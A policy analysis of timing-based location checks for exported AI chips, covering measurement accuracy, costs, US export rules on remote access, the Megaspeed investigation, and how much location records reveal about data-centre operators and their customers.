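The 2 ms reply also rules out Kuala Lumpur, about 315 km away, but not Johor Bahru, just across the causeway, or the nearest Indonesian islands. The Malaysian shore is about 20 km from downtown Singapore, so a reply would have to arrive within 0.2 ms to show that the chip was still in Singapore. If signing took about a millisecond, even a chip in the same building as the landmark would fail.

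Adding a second landmark in Johor Bahru would not settle whether the chip is in Singapore or Johor, even if the Singapore landmark got a quick reply and the Johor one a slow reply. The formula gives only a maximum distance, and the slow reply could come from a chip in Singapore or from a chip in Johor whose network sends traffic by a longer route. Owners may also try to distort the timings, so a slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away.

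For the same reason, landmarks inside China would do little to show that a chip is outside it. A landmark helps show this only if it is in permitted territory and close enough to the chip to get a quick response.

South Korea needs several such landmarks despite its small size. In the 2024 blog post, the typical round-trip time between Microsoft's two Korean cloud regions, in and around Seoul and Busan, was 10 ms. The cities are only about 325 km apart, but a 10 ms round trip allows a distance of 1,000 km in fibre or 1,500 km in a vacuum, which is enough to reach China. A landmark in Seoul therefore can't show that a chip in Busan is outside China. To rule out North Korea, which the post puts 38 km from its server in Seoul, the reply would have to arrive within 0.38 ms.

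### Calibration

The fibre formula gives a loose upper limit on distance because it assumes a perfectly straight cable and no delays. Real connections are slower, and calibrating for this produces smaller circles. The best-documented version is in *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), which describes a way for computers in blockchain networks to prove where they are.

In their system, each landmark pings other machines at known places and plots the distance to each against the round-trip time. It then draws a line along the upper edge of the points to show the greatest distance at which any machine has answered within a given time. In one plot, machines that took about 30 ms to answer were between about 400 and 1,500 km away. The fibre formula would have allowed 3,000 km, so calibration halved the radius.

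Sheng and colleagues tested how much this helped with 450 landmarks and ordinary computers in the United States. They could confirm about 67 per cent of the computers' locations to within 1,000 km using the fibre limit alone, about 85 per cent using an earlier calibration method that fits a straight line for each landmark, and about 95 per cent using their own curve.

The smaller circles give a weaker guarantee that the chip is inside them. A calibration curve is based on past network speeds, and a new cable or a better routing agreement can make the network faster. Under the implementation proposal, about 95 per cent of the measured points would fall below the curve. The other 5 per cent come from machines that were farther away than the curve would allow. If a chip's connection were as fast as theirs, the check would underestimate its distance from the landmark and might wrongly clear it.

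Regular recalibration reduces this risk but does not remove it. A calibrated circle is useful for narrowing down where a chip probably is or deciding which chips to look at first. To show that a chip near a border is not on the wrong side, the regulator would do better to use a physical limit and a nearby landmark.

### How accurate the method was on ordinary computers

Most of the accuracy figures in the debate come from studies published between 2022 and 2024. These studies tested ordinary computers connected to the internet, not AI chips.

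In *VerLoc* (2022), Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz located machines in Europe to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500, according to the implementation proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that their software estimates the distance to each landmark, then finds the most likely location using gradient descent, which adjusts a guess in small steps. The result is a best guess that may be closer to the truth than the middle of a set of overlapping circles, but unlike the circles, it doesn't let a regulator rule out any locations.

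Sheng and colleagues measured a stricter quantity they call uncertainty, which is the farthest a machine could be from where it claims to be. They pinged 450 small devices in the United States that belong to RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network for measuring the internet. The pings came from their own landmarks in commercial clouds, with 34 in the United States, two in Canada and one in Mexico. For the largest test, they used other RIPE Atlas devices as landmarks.

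| Landmarks | US hosts with an uncertainty below 100 km | US hosts with an uncertainty below 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

Even with 450 landmarks, more than half of the hosts could not be located to within 100 km. Some had such poor connections to neighbouring networks that extra landmarks hardly helped. The implementation proposal therefore overstates the precision when it describes it as similar to the European figure of 100 km.

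Sheng and colleagues also tested 206 hosts in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba that falsely claimed to be in the United States. Every one had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so a limit of 1,000 km caught them all. The same limit wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the genuine US hosts with 450 landmarks and 20 per cent with 22. Raising the limit to 1,500 km cut the wrongful rejections to 2 per cent but let a tenth of the false claims through.

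These results are encouraging for a large country whose hosts are mostly far from any border. They are of little use for Gdansk, because a host that had moved only 100 km could easily stay under a limit of 1,000 km. The measurements also used plain pings, because RIPE Atlas devices can't run the team's program for signed replies, so they leave out any time that signing would add.

Ma and colleagues reported a much smaller error in 2023. IAPS cites their work as evidence that recent algorithms can bring the median error below 10 km if landmarks are plentiful and well placed. Ten kilometres corresponds to a tenth of a millisecond, which leaves almost no room for delay from an unusual route. In 2024, Cho and colleagues studied how to choose landmarks more efficiently. The implementation proposal cites their work as a sign that a check could use fewer landmarks without losing accuracy, but doesn't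 give a number.

It isn't clear whether AI chips would do better or worse than these hosts. They sit in data centres, which usually have excellent connections, whereas some ordinary hosts are behind home routers. But an AI chip has to receive the request through another processor and sign the reply, while an ordinary host can answer a ping with almost no processing.

### Tests on AI chips

Alpay and Alpay (2026) report the most detailed published measurements on AI-chip servers in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented servers containing Nvidia chips and checked whether the servers were where the cloud providers said they were. For a server with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, they used 169 RIPE Atlas devices as landmarks. The quickest reply took 0.79 ms, which put the server within 79 km of the nearest landmark. Together, the readings placed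 it within 44 km of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tested.

The result was worse for a server with a V100, a much older chip. Using 167 landmarks around the world, Alpay and Alpay placed it within 270 km of its declared site. The difference came mainly from how near the landmarks were, rather than from the chips. The B200 had a landmark close by, whereas the tightest circle for the V100 had a radius of 298 km.

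Another of their runs shows how imprecise a sparse network can be. They pinged 48 fixed measurement points from a server that its provider listed in Sofia, and 30 answered. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik, so they had to use other evidence about the server's network to choose between Iceland and Bulgaria.

The landmarks also need checking. In the B200 test, one landmark answered in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from as far away as its registered location. That location had presumably been recorded wrongly. Alpay and Alpay could discard the reading because they had 168 others to compare it with, but a regulator with three landmarks in a region might have trouble telling which one was wrong.

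These tests are a good guide to how well response times over the internet can locate a server that holds an AI chip. But the landmarks timed replies from the server's network port and didn't ask the chip for a signature, so the results leave out any delay the chip would add. An extra millisecond would widen the B200's circle from 79 km to 179 km. A signed check could do about as well as these tests if the chip replied very quickly or the landmark timed the signature separately.

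Avellar and Grunewald say that a "rudimentary version" of the full method has also worked on H100 chips, and CAIS Action Fund speaks of working prototypes. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, adds that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on Google's machines. None of these sources gives the distances, the number of landmarks or the size of the errors. The prototype is therefore evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but not of how precisely the check would locate the chip.

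Nvidia has been almost as vague about the accuracy of its own software. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a Reuters report from December 2025, cites an Nvidia official as saying that the software times communication with Nvidia's servers and locates a chip about as accurately as other internet-based services. Those services range from very accurate to useless, depending on the place. CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

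By the fibre formula, placing a chip within a 32 km circle requires a reply within about a third of a millisecond. This is plausible if the chip is in the same city as a landmark, has a direct connection and has almost no computing to do. CAIS Action Fund's less demanding figure of 80 km allows 0.8 ms. The B200 server narrowly met that limit and the V100 server did not, so Commerce shouldn't assume the method can achieve 80 km everywhere.

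### What precision costs

The several dozen landmarks needed for exclusion checks would be cheap. In 2024 IAPS tentatively estimated that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, forty servers would cost at most $120,000 to set up and $260,000 a year to run.

A network with landmarks near the world's major data centres would be larger. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Avellar and Grunewald give the same range for the annual cost and estimate that developing the chip's firmware would cost under $1 million. Part of the increase comes from the higher price per server, which is about four times the top of the older range. At $25,000 each, forty landmarks for exclusion checks would cost $1 million a year.

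Scattering more landmarks across a country brings diminishing returns. In the US test by Sheng and colleagues, going from 22 to 450 landmarks only slightly more than doubled the share of hosts with an uncertainty below 100 km. It makes more sense to put landmarks where the chips are. If an operator has 10,000 chips in one building in Busan, a single landmark in Busan will improve the check more than fifty landmarks elsewhere in Asia would.

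Running that landmark for a year would cost less than one smuggled chip. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that the chips smuggled to China in 2024 were worth $5 billion to $7 billion, which comes to at least $35,000 per chip.

The network's operator might not need to buy servers. The H100 demonstration used rented ones, and commercial networks of a suitable size already exist. IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, uses its *ProbeNet* network to check where those addresses are located. IPinfo says ProbeNet has more than 1,400 measurement points in 176 countries and can reach half of the networks that make up the internet in under 2 ms. That puts them within 200 km of a measurement point, which is precise enough to rule out China from Kuala Lumpur but too coarse for Gdansk.

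However, a rented server may have an indirect connection to the chip. The implementation proposal recommends data centres that connect directly to the chip users' internet providers, because private backbone networks, which carry traffic between a company's own sites, can add delay. A landmark in the right city may still give poor results if its traffic leaves the city before it reaches the chip. Paying for more servers won't fix that, so the regulator would have to test the connection to each important data centre and perhaps ask the operator for a better one.

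### Why not use GPS or an IP address?

GPS is far more precise than delay-based checks. IAPS gives its usual accuracy as about 3 to 100 metres, which would be enough to identify a building. But AI Frontiers points out that satellite signals often can't get through data centre walls, and ordinary GPS signals carry no protection against forgery. The receiver also calculates and reports its own position, so the regulator has to trust equipment in the owner's hands, whereas in a delay-based check the landmark makes the measurement.

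Looking up the chip's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, takes even less work. A database matches the address to a place, often using information the network's owner registered. The lookup can serve as a cross-check, and might have led Alpay and Alpay to prefer Sofia to Reykjavik. But the chip may be far from the place where its connection meets the internet. Good databases deal with this by timing pings to the address, as IPinfo does from its 1,400 measurement points, but these timings are subject to the same detours and delays as other response-time measurements.

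## Why a correct location does not identify the user

A location check can confirm that a chip is in the right building without showing whether anyone is using it illegally. Under export law, that also depends on who operates the chip and, since November 2026, on who rents it. More precise distance measurements help a little to identify the operator, but they don't help to identify the customer.

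### A server in Johor

Suppose an imaginary Malaysian company, Johor Compute, owns 5,000 H100s in a data centre outside Johor Bahru. It rents 800 of them to an AI developer headquartered in Shanghai, whose engineers log in over the internet and never visit Malaysia. A landmark server in Singapore could easily show that the chips are far from China.

The operator's name comes from the chip registry, which links the chip's signature to Johor Compute. This works whether the timing places the chip within 300 km or within 300 metres. Knowing the building helps mainly when the registry is out of date, for example because Johor Compute has sold the chips without reporting it. Even then, the address may not identify the new operator, since many data centres rent space to several companies.

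Locating the chips more precisely doesn't help identify the customer. The landmark times messages between itself and the chip, and the engineers' connection from Shanghai is separate traffic that never passes through the landmark. If Johor Compute ended the Shanghai contract and rented the same 800 chips to a hospital in Penang, the round-trip times and signatures would not change. An inspector in the server room would find the same serial numbers in the same racks. Only Johor Compute's contracts, bills and access logs would show the difference, and they might list an intermediary instead of the real user.

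### Chinese buyers outside China

An operator can also be a locally registered company with a foreign owner. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* summarises a South China Morning Post report that some Chinese AI firms bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One source told the newspaper that the total was probably in the hundreds of thousands. That is a rough figure from one person, but it is higher than the estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. A chip that a subsidiary buys and installs at the declared address would pass every location check.

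Tom's Hardware describes these purchases as legal, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagrees. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that exporters need a licence to supply a company in any country if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

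BIS dates this requirement to November 2023. The confusion arose because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, absorbed the requirement in January 2025. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements, and exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too.

The guidance also lets bona fide data-centre operators keep using the chips they have "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets this as covering chips that arrived without a valid licence. A chip could therefore be in the declared building with the declared operator even though it was exported without a licence.

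### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing.

US and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed in June 2025 for an in-person end-use check, according to a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into the company.

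On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS will refuse these licences by default. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say a diversion occurred. The day after the filing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law.

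Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It also says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

BIS's wording covers diversion to "unauthorized end uses or end users", which could mean that chips went to China or that they stayed in Southeast Asia and were used by the wrong people. If every chip Megaspeed bought sent a signed reply to a nearby landmark in Southeast Asia, that would be strong evidence that none was in China at the time. But the replies would not show who was using the chips, and neither would a census that only counted GPUs. The law firm's review of compliance practices might show this if it included customer contracts.

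The listing also shows why an operator's name may not be enough. It covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, some of which don't have Megaspeed in their names. One is Speedmatrix, which ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) identifies as a Malaysian subsidiary. An inspector who found Speedmatrix's name on a server room door would need corporate records to connect it to Megaspeed. A separate BIS rule would extend controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears*. Until then, the listing does not automatically cover affiliates that BIS has not named.

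### What the law now says about remote use

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies worked on the understanding that providing computing power was not an export, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. On that understanding, Johor Compute could buy its chips lawfully and rent them to Shanghai without asking BIS.

BIS changed this in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

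The rule controls the chip's end use instead of treating each login as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the test. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip needs a licence if they know it will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

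A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, this is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750 \text{ H100s}$$

The Shanghai developer's 800 chips are above the threshold and 700 would be below it, but the chips would be in the same building either way.

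The rule also covers changes of use after export. If Johor Compute bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rented 800 of them to a customer in Shanghai, the new contract could require a licence even though the chips had not moved or changed owners. Location checks could not detect this kind of violation.

BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which are networked to work as a unified whole, so Johor Compute could not avoid the threshold by splitting the 800 chips between two linked sites. But the developer might be able to rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, 2,100 in total, without any operator crossing the threshold. BIS would have to compare customer records from all three to notice. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the way BIS adds up capacity as issues for companies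 to raise.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat may not worry an operator that has all the American chips it wants. The rule also requires licences for shipments to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parents. This should give BIS more information about users in those countries before the chips arrive.

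The US House passed a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026. It would authorise BIS to control remote access itself where use of the technology could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill still needed Senate approval, and in July 2026 Avellar and Grunewald described it as under consideration.

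Supporters of the Senate version argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote use, according to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025). Avellar and Grunewald thought BIS already had some authority, since it could attach cloud restrictions to chip licences or regulate services that Americans provide. BIS seems to agree, given its November rule, though a statute would make its authority easier to defend in court if an operator challenged it.

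A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports would help when an honest provider has a suspicious customer, but less when the provider is complicit in the misuse.

### Checks that address the user

Avellar and Grunewald describe four checks on users and uses, and rate each for effectiveness and for intrusiveness, meaning how much access it needs to a company's premises, systems or sensitive information. The table includes their rating of delay-based location checks for comparison.

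| Check | What it examines | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer due diligence | Who owns and controls the buyer | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of due diligence | Whether the exporter vetted the buyer properly | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business comparison | Whether the declared use fits the buyer's business | Low | Not invasive |
| Audit of computing capacity sold | How much computing each cloud customer received | Medium | Relatively invasive |
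| Delay-based location check | Where the chip is | High | Not invasive |

A medium rating means the check gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. A low rating means a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results. Each rating applies only to the question its check is meant to answer, so the location check's high rating does not help find the Shanghai developer.

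**Customer due diligence**, often called "know your customer", starts with the exporter collecting documents on the buyer's ownership structure, executives, major shareholders, data-centre addresses and intended use of the chips. The exporter then screens these details against government blacklists, usually with commercial software that searches corporate records. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve this for high-risk sales, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business.

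This could have caught some of the purchases by Chinese subsidiaries, if the software's data included the parent company. But the exporter's customer is usually the operator. Vetting Johor Compute doesn't reveal the Shanghai developer, which may not sign its contract until a year after the sale. To identify the developer, Johor Compute would have to vet its own customers and keep doing so as they changed.

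Under BIS guidance, exporters must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not "self-blind" to avoid responsibility, for example by telling sales staff to discourage talk of the intended use. This matters for the November rule, which depends on what the parties know.

**Audits of due diligence** check that exporters have done this work. Accredited auditors or software platforms would produce a report on each buyer above a certain size, and BIS would compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find buyers that nobody had vetted. The main weakness is that exporters themselves report which buyers cross the threshold, so a dishonest exporter could leave one out. Checking shipping records would reduce this risk for chips but would not reveal who later rents them.

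BIS already relies on similar paperwork for some sales to China itself. In January 2026 it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, provided exporters certify that their Chinese customers vet users to keep the military out (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). An H200 in Shanghai may therefore be where its licence says it should be, and the main question is who is using it. Khawam cites researchers at the Center for a New American Security who found "significant verification challenges" in these certifications, partly because buyers can redirect chips within China.

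**Line-of-business comparisons** check whether what customers say they will do matches what their public records suggest. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of GPUs would stand out, but an AI developer, or a front company that described itself as one, would not. The comparison is even less useful for a cloud operator, because its business is to buy large numbers of chips for other people to use.

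**Audits of computing capacity** come closest to answering the question about Johor Compute. The cloud provider goes through its allocation logs and bills and calculates how much work each customer's chips have done:

$$\text{operations} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{chips}$$

If the Shanghai developer ran its 800 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the total would be about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Providers would report these totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year.

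That total isn't what the November rule measures, because the rule counts capacity instead of work done. Read literally, the rule would cover a customer that rented 800 H100s for one day but not one that rented 700 for a year, although the second could do about 320 times as much computing. An auditor enforcing the rule would need to know how many chips each customer had at once, which the allocation logs should also show.

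Customers could still divide their work among providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They call the audit only "relatively invasive", which seems to understate it. Their own definition of "invasive" includes access to sensitive, proprietary information about a company's operations, and a list of customers and how much computing each bought seems to qualify. They would limit the audits to large customers in high-risk places, but that would still cover many lawful customers.

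### Is location worth checking anyway?

Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, calls chip tracking a mirage in a Tech Policy Press article and gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server. An American firm might be using it for cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, along with many others, to train AI models. Hoefer would prefer better customer vetting, tighter oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud infrastructure.

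Hoefer is right that location can't distinguish between these two cases, but it can distinguish both from a third, in which the GPU has been moved from Singapore to Shenzhen. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs.

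Customer vetting is weak against shell companies, because a shell company's paperwork may be in order on the day of the sale and the company may be gone before anyone can audit it. A location check can still flag the chips after the company has gone, because they will either stop responding or respond too slowly to pass.

The user checks also depend on the chips being where the operator says they are. Suppose Johor Compute's logs show all 5,000 H100s serving Malaysian banks, but 2,000 of the chips are in Shenzhen. An auditor who saw only the logs might accept them. Signed replies from all 5,000 chips would rule out that deception, and the auditor could then focus on whether the banks were real customers.

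Renting is also easier to reverse than smuggling. Johor Compute can cut off the Shanghai developer within minutes if BIS objects, but a chip smuggled to Shenzhen is hard to recover.

The strongest argument for Hoefer's view is that Chinese firms can switch methods. If location checks make smuggling harder, renting chips and buying them through subsidiaries become more attractive, and the reported scale of subsidiary purchases suggests that these methods can give firms access to many chips. Location checks would still prevent physical re-export, but how much they reduced China's access to computing power would depend on the November rule. Enforcing that rule requires ownership records and customer logs, which more precise location data cannot replace.

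## What each level of precision exposes about operators and customers

More precise location data rarely identifies an operator's customers, but it can reveal a lot about the operator, such as where its sites are and how quickly it is filling them. Each chip signs its reply to a location check, so whoever keeps the records can count an operator's working chips even if the checks are too imprecise to distinguish Malaysia from Indonesia.

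### How far a reading narrows the search

Suppose an observer knows of *N* facilities that could hold a chip, and a location check leaves *n* of them possible. If all the facilities are equally likely, the check yields

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

bits of information about the site. Each bit halves the list of candidates.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a study, co-written by Oxford researchers, that counted 132 AI computing hubs in 33 countries. The United States had 26 and China had 22. On those figures, a check that only rules out China leaves 110 hubs and gives 0.26 bits of information about which hub holds the chip. Placing the chip in the United States gives 2.3 bits. The other 31 countries have 84 hubs, fewer than three each on average, and placing a chip in a country with three hubs gives 5.5 bits. The same country-level rule therefore exposes operators in countries with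 few hubs much more than operators in the United States.

The table continues the calculation for a chip that the observer already knows is in the United States, so *N* is 26. The total comes from the study, but the number of hubs inside each circle is an assumption made for illustration.

| Radius of the circle | Hubs left in a crowded region | Bits | Hubs left around an isolated hub | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
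| 300 km | 6 | 2.1 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 50 km | 3 | 3.1 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 1 km | 1 | 4.7 | 1 | 4.7 |

Locating a chip to within 300 km reveals as much about an isolated hub as locating it to within 1 km. Hubs could easily be that isolated if all 26 were spread evenly across the contiguous United States, because each would have about 310,000 square kilometres, while a circle with a radius of 300 km covers only 283,000. In practice, data centres cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centres, covers seven sites in Ohio and seven in Virginia, so an operator there has others nearby.

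The measure has two weaknesses. It depends on the observer's list, which may leave out many smaller facilities, and it doesn't show how many candidates remain, which matters as much as the number of bits. If every hub in the example had nine unlisted facilities nearby, a 300 km reading in the crowded region would still yield 2.1 bits but leave 60 candidates instead of six.

The measure also treats a large facility and a small one as equally likely to hold a given chip. Suppose a circle contains one site with 100,000 chips and another with 1,000. The formula counts two candidates, but an observer who guesses the larger site for a randomly chosen chip will be right 99 per cent of the time. Large operators therefore get less protection from small neighbours than the count suggests.

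### From country to rack

The next table shows what an observer could learn at each level of precision. The entries are inferences from what location records would contain, not findings from real ones.

| What the check establishes | From one reading | From repeated readings | From readings joined to a registry or internet address |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is outside restricted countries | The chip is switched on and connected | When it goes offline and for how long | How many working chips each owner has, and how fast the number is growing |
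| Its country | Which national market it serves, perhaps | Moves across borders | How each owner divides its chips between countries |
| Its metropolitan area | A short list of possible sites | Moves between cities | The probable building, if the owner has few sites there |
| Its site | The building or campus | Deliveries, removals and outages at that address | Each owner's chips at the address, and the customer if there is only one |
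| Its rack | The chip's position in the room | Repairs and rearrangements | The layout of each cluster, and possibly how the operator divides the room between customers |

Someone who knows only which metropolitan area a data centre is in may still be able to find the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers found a group of Amazon data centres after reading that some were in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The county covers about 1,900 square kilometres, roughly the area of a circle with a 25 km radius.

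That search shows that someone with satellite images can find a large facility's address from its approximate location. A company with 500 chips in a rented room would be much harder to find this way, because the building might look like any other office or warehouse.

Timing over the internet can't identify a rack. Moving a chip one metre changes the round-trip time by about 10 nanoseconds, and signing the reply could take up to 100,000 times as long. Rack-level records would come from inspections instead. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors take geotagged photographs of the equipment and screenshots of the inventory records, then upload everything to a BIS database. Anyone who got into that database would see the equipment and inventory records as well as the locations.

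Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections "invasive" and delay-based checks "not invasive". These ratings fairly compare how much access each method needs, but they leave out what an observer could learn from a year of stored replies.

### What a year of replies adds up to

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks Johor Compute's 5,000 H100s every hour. Each record contains the chip's identifier, the time of the check, the round-trip time and the internet address the reply came from. The round-trip times show only that the chips are within 1,000 km of the landmark.

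In March, 1,000 new identifiers begin to respond. The observer learns that Johor Compute has expanded by a fifth, perhaps before its investors do. In June, 2,000 chips stop responding simultaneously and return six hours later with the same round-trip times, which suggests a power cut, a network fault or planned maintenance. In September, 500 chips stop responding for five days, then respond from a different internet address and take 2 ms longer. Johor Compute may have opened a second site or changed its internet provider.

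The observer can also interpret smaller changes, because relatively few chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in which the data centre replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, Johor Compute would replace about 22 chips a year. If 300 identifiers disappeared permanently, ordinary failures would be unlikely to explain the loss.

None of these inferences needs a precise location. A smaller circle would help settle whether the 500 chips had moved, but the fleet size, the expansion and the outage come from linking replies to identifiers over time. The frequency of the checks matters more here than their precision. A monthly check would probably miss the six-hour outage but would still detect the expansion.

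The observer can sort the fleet into groups by internet address. Chips that always answer through the same address are probably in the same place, and two groups with different addresses and round-trip times may be at two sites, even if the company has announced only one. A company can make the groups harder to tell apart by sending all its replies through a single gateway, but that would add delay for the more distant site and might make the chips there fail the check.

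Some proposals call for collecting more network data to catch cheating. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests using network infrastructure data to corroborate the timings. IAPS suggests tracing the route of each message, consulting internet providers' logs and working with the exchanges where networks meet. These steps would make it harder to fake a location, but the checker would also learn which companies connect the site to the internet and possibly where their cables enter it.

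### When the country names the site, or the site names the customer

If a country has only one large AI facility, a country-level check identifies the site of almost any large group of chips there. Measuring to within 50 km or 1 km adds nothing, since *N* and *n* are both 1. According to the study ITPro reports, South Africa was the only country in Africa with AI computing in the public cloud, and Brazil was the only one in South America. If an observer knows that an AI chip on either continent belongs to a public cloud, the continent alone identifies the country.

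Malaysia is a less extreme example. Epoch AI's overview of international facilities lists two Malaysian sites, Nusajaya and Kempas, both in the Johor Bahru area and under the name DayOne. An observer who learned that a very large cluster was in Malaysia could reasonably guess DayOne without consulting a registry. The guess would be much weaker for a small cluster, because Malaysia has other data centres too small to appear in the overview.

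A location precise enough to give an address can identify the customer. Epoch AI lists a data centre in Abilene, Texas, as OpenAI Stargate Abilene, owned by Oracle, and one in New Carlisle, Indiana, as Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, owned by Amazon. A chip registry might record only Oracle or Amazon, but the address would lead an observer to OpenAI or Anthropic, even though the timing signals contain no information about either company.

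This works only if one customer uses all or nearly all of the building. Epoch AI cautions that it sometimes can't tell who uses a data centre or how much of it they use, because the arrangements are often secret. When the observer knows the customer, the log records that customer's capacity. Competitors would want to know, for example, if 20,000 more chips started responding to location checks from a building that serves one AI developer.

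### Does a ping give the exact location?

Supporters of delay-based checks often say that the checks don't reveal a chip's exact location. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a check would reveal "not even where exactly the chip is". Transformer describes the method the same way. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* goes further and says that ping-based checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance.

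Joseph Hoefer warned in Tech Policy Press that tracking could create a global digital footprint that would "broadcast sensitive locations". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, commenting on the original bill, worried that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn the locations of chips in government, military and business systems. It noted that the risk would extend beyond exported chips, since manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States.

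Neither side cites a test of what real location records would disclose. The published measurements support Burga for now. Alpay and Alpay's most precise result placed a server with a B200 chip within an area extending 44 km from the claimed data centre, which is precise enough to identify a city but not a building.

But that result depended on where the landmarks were. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says that a delay-based check would typically have only country-level precision, but that the precision can be "very high" if the landmark is very close to the chip. A landmark in the same building could in principle get a reply within 0.01 ms, which would place the chip within 1 km.

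A signature that takes a millisecond would limit precision to about 100 km, so a slow chip gives its owner some unintended privacy unless the landmark times the signature separately. No published test has located an AI chip to within 1 km, so precision at that level is inferred from physics.

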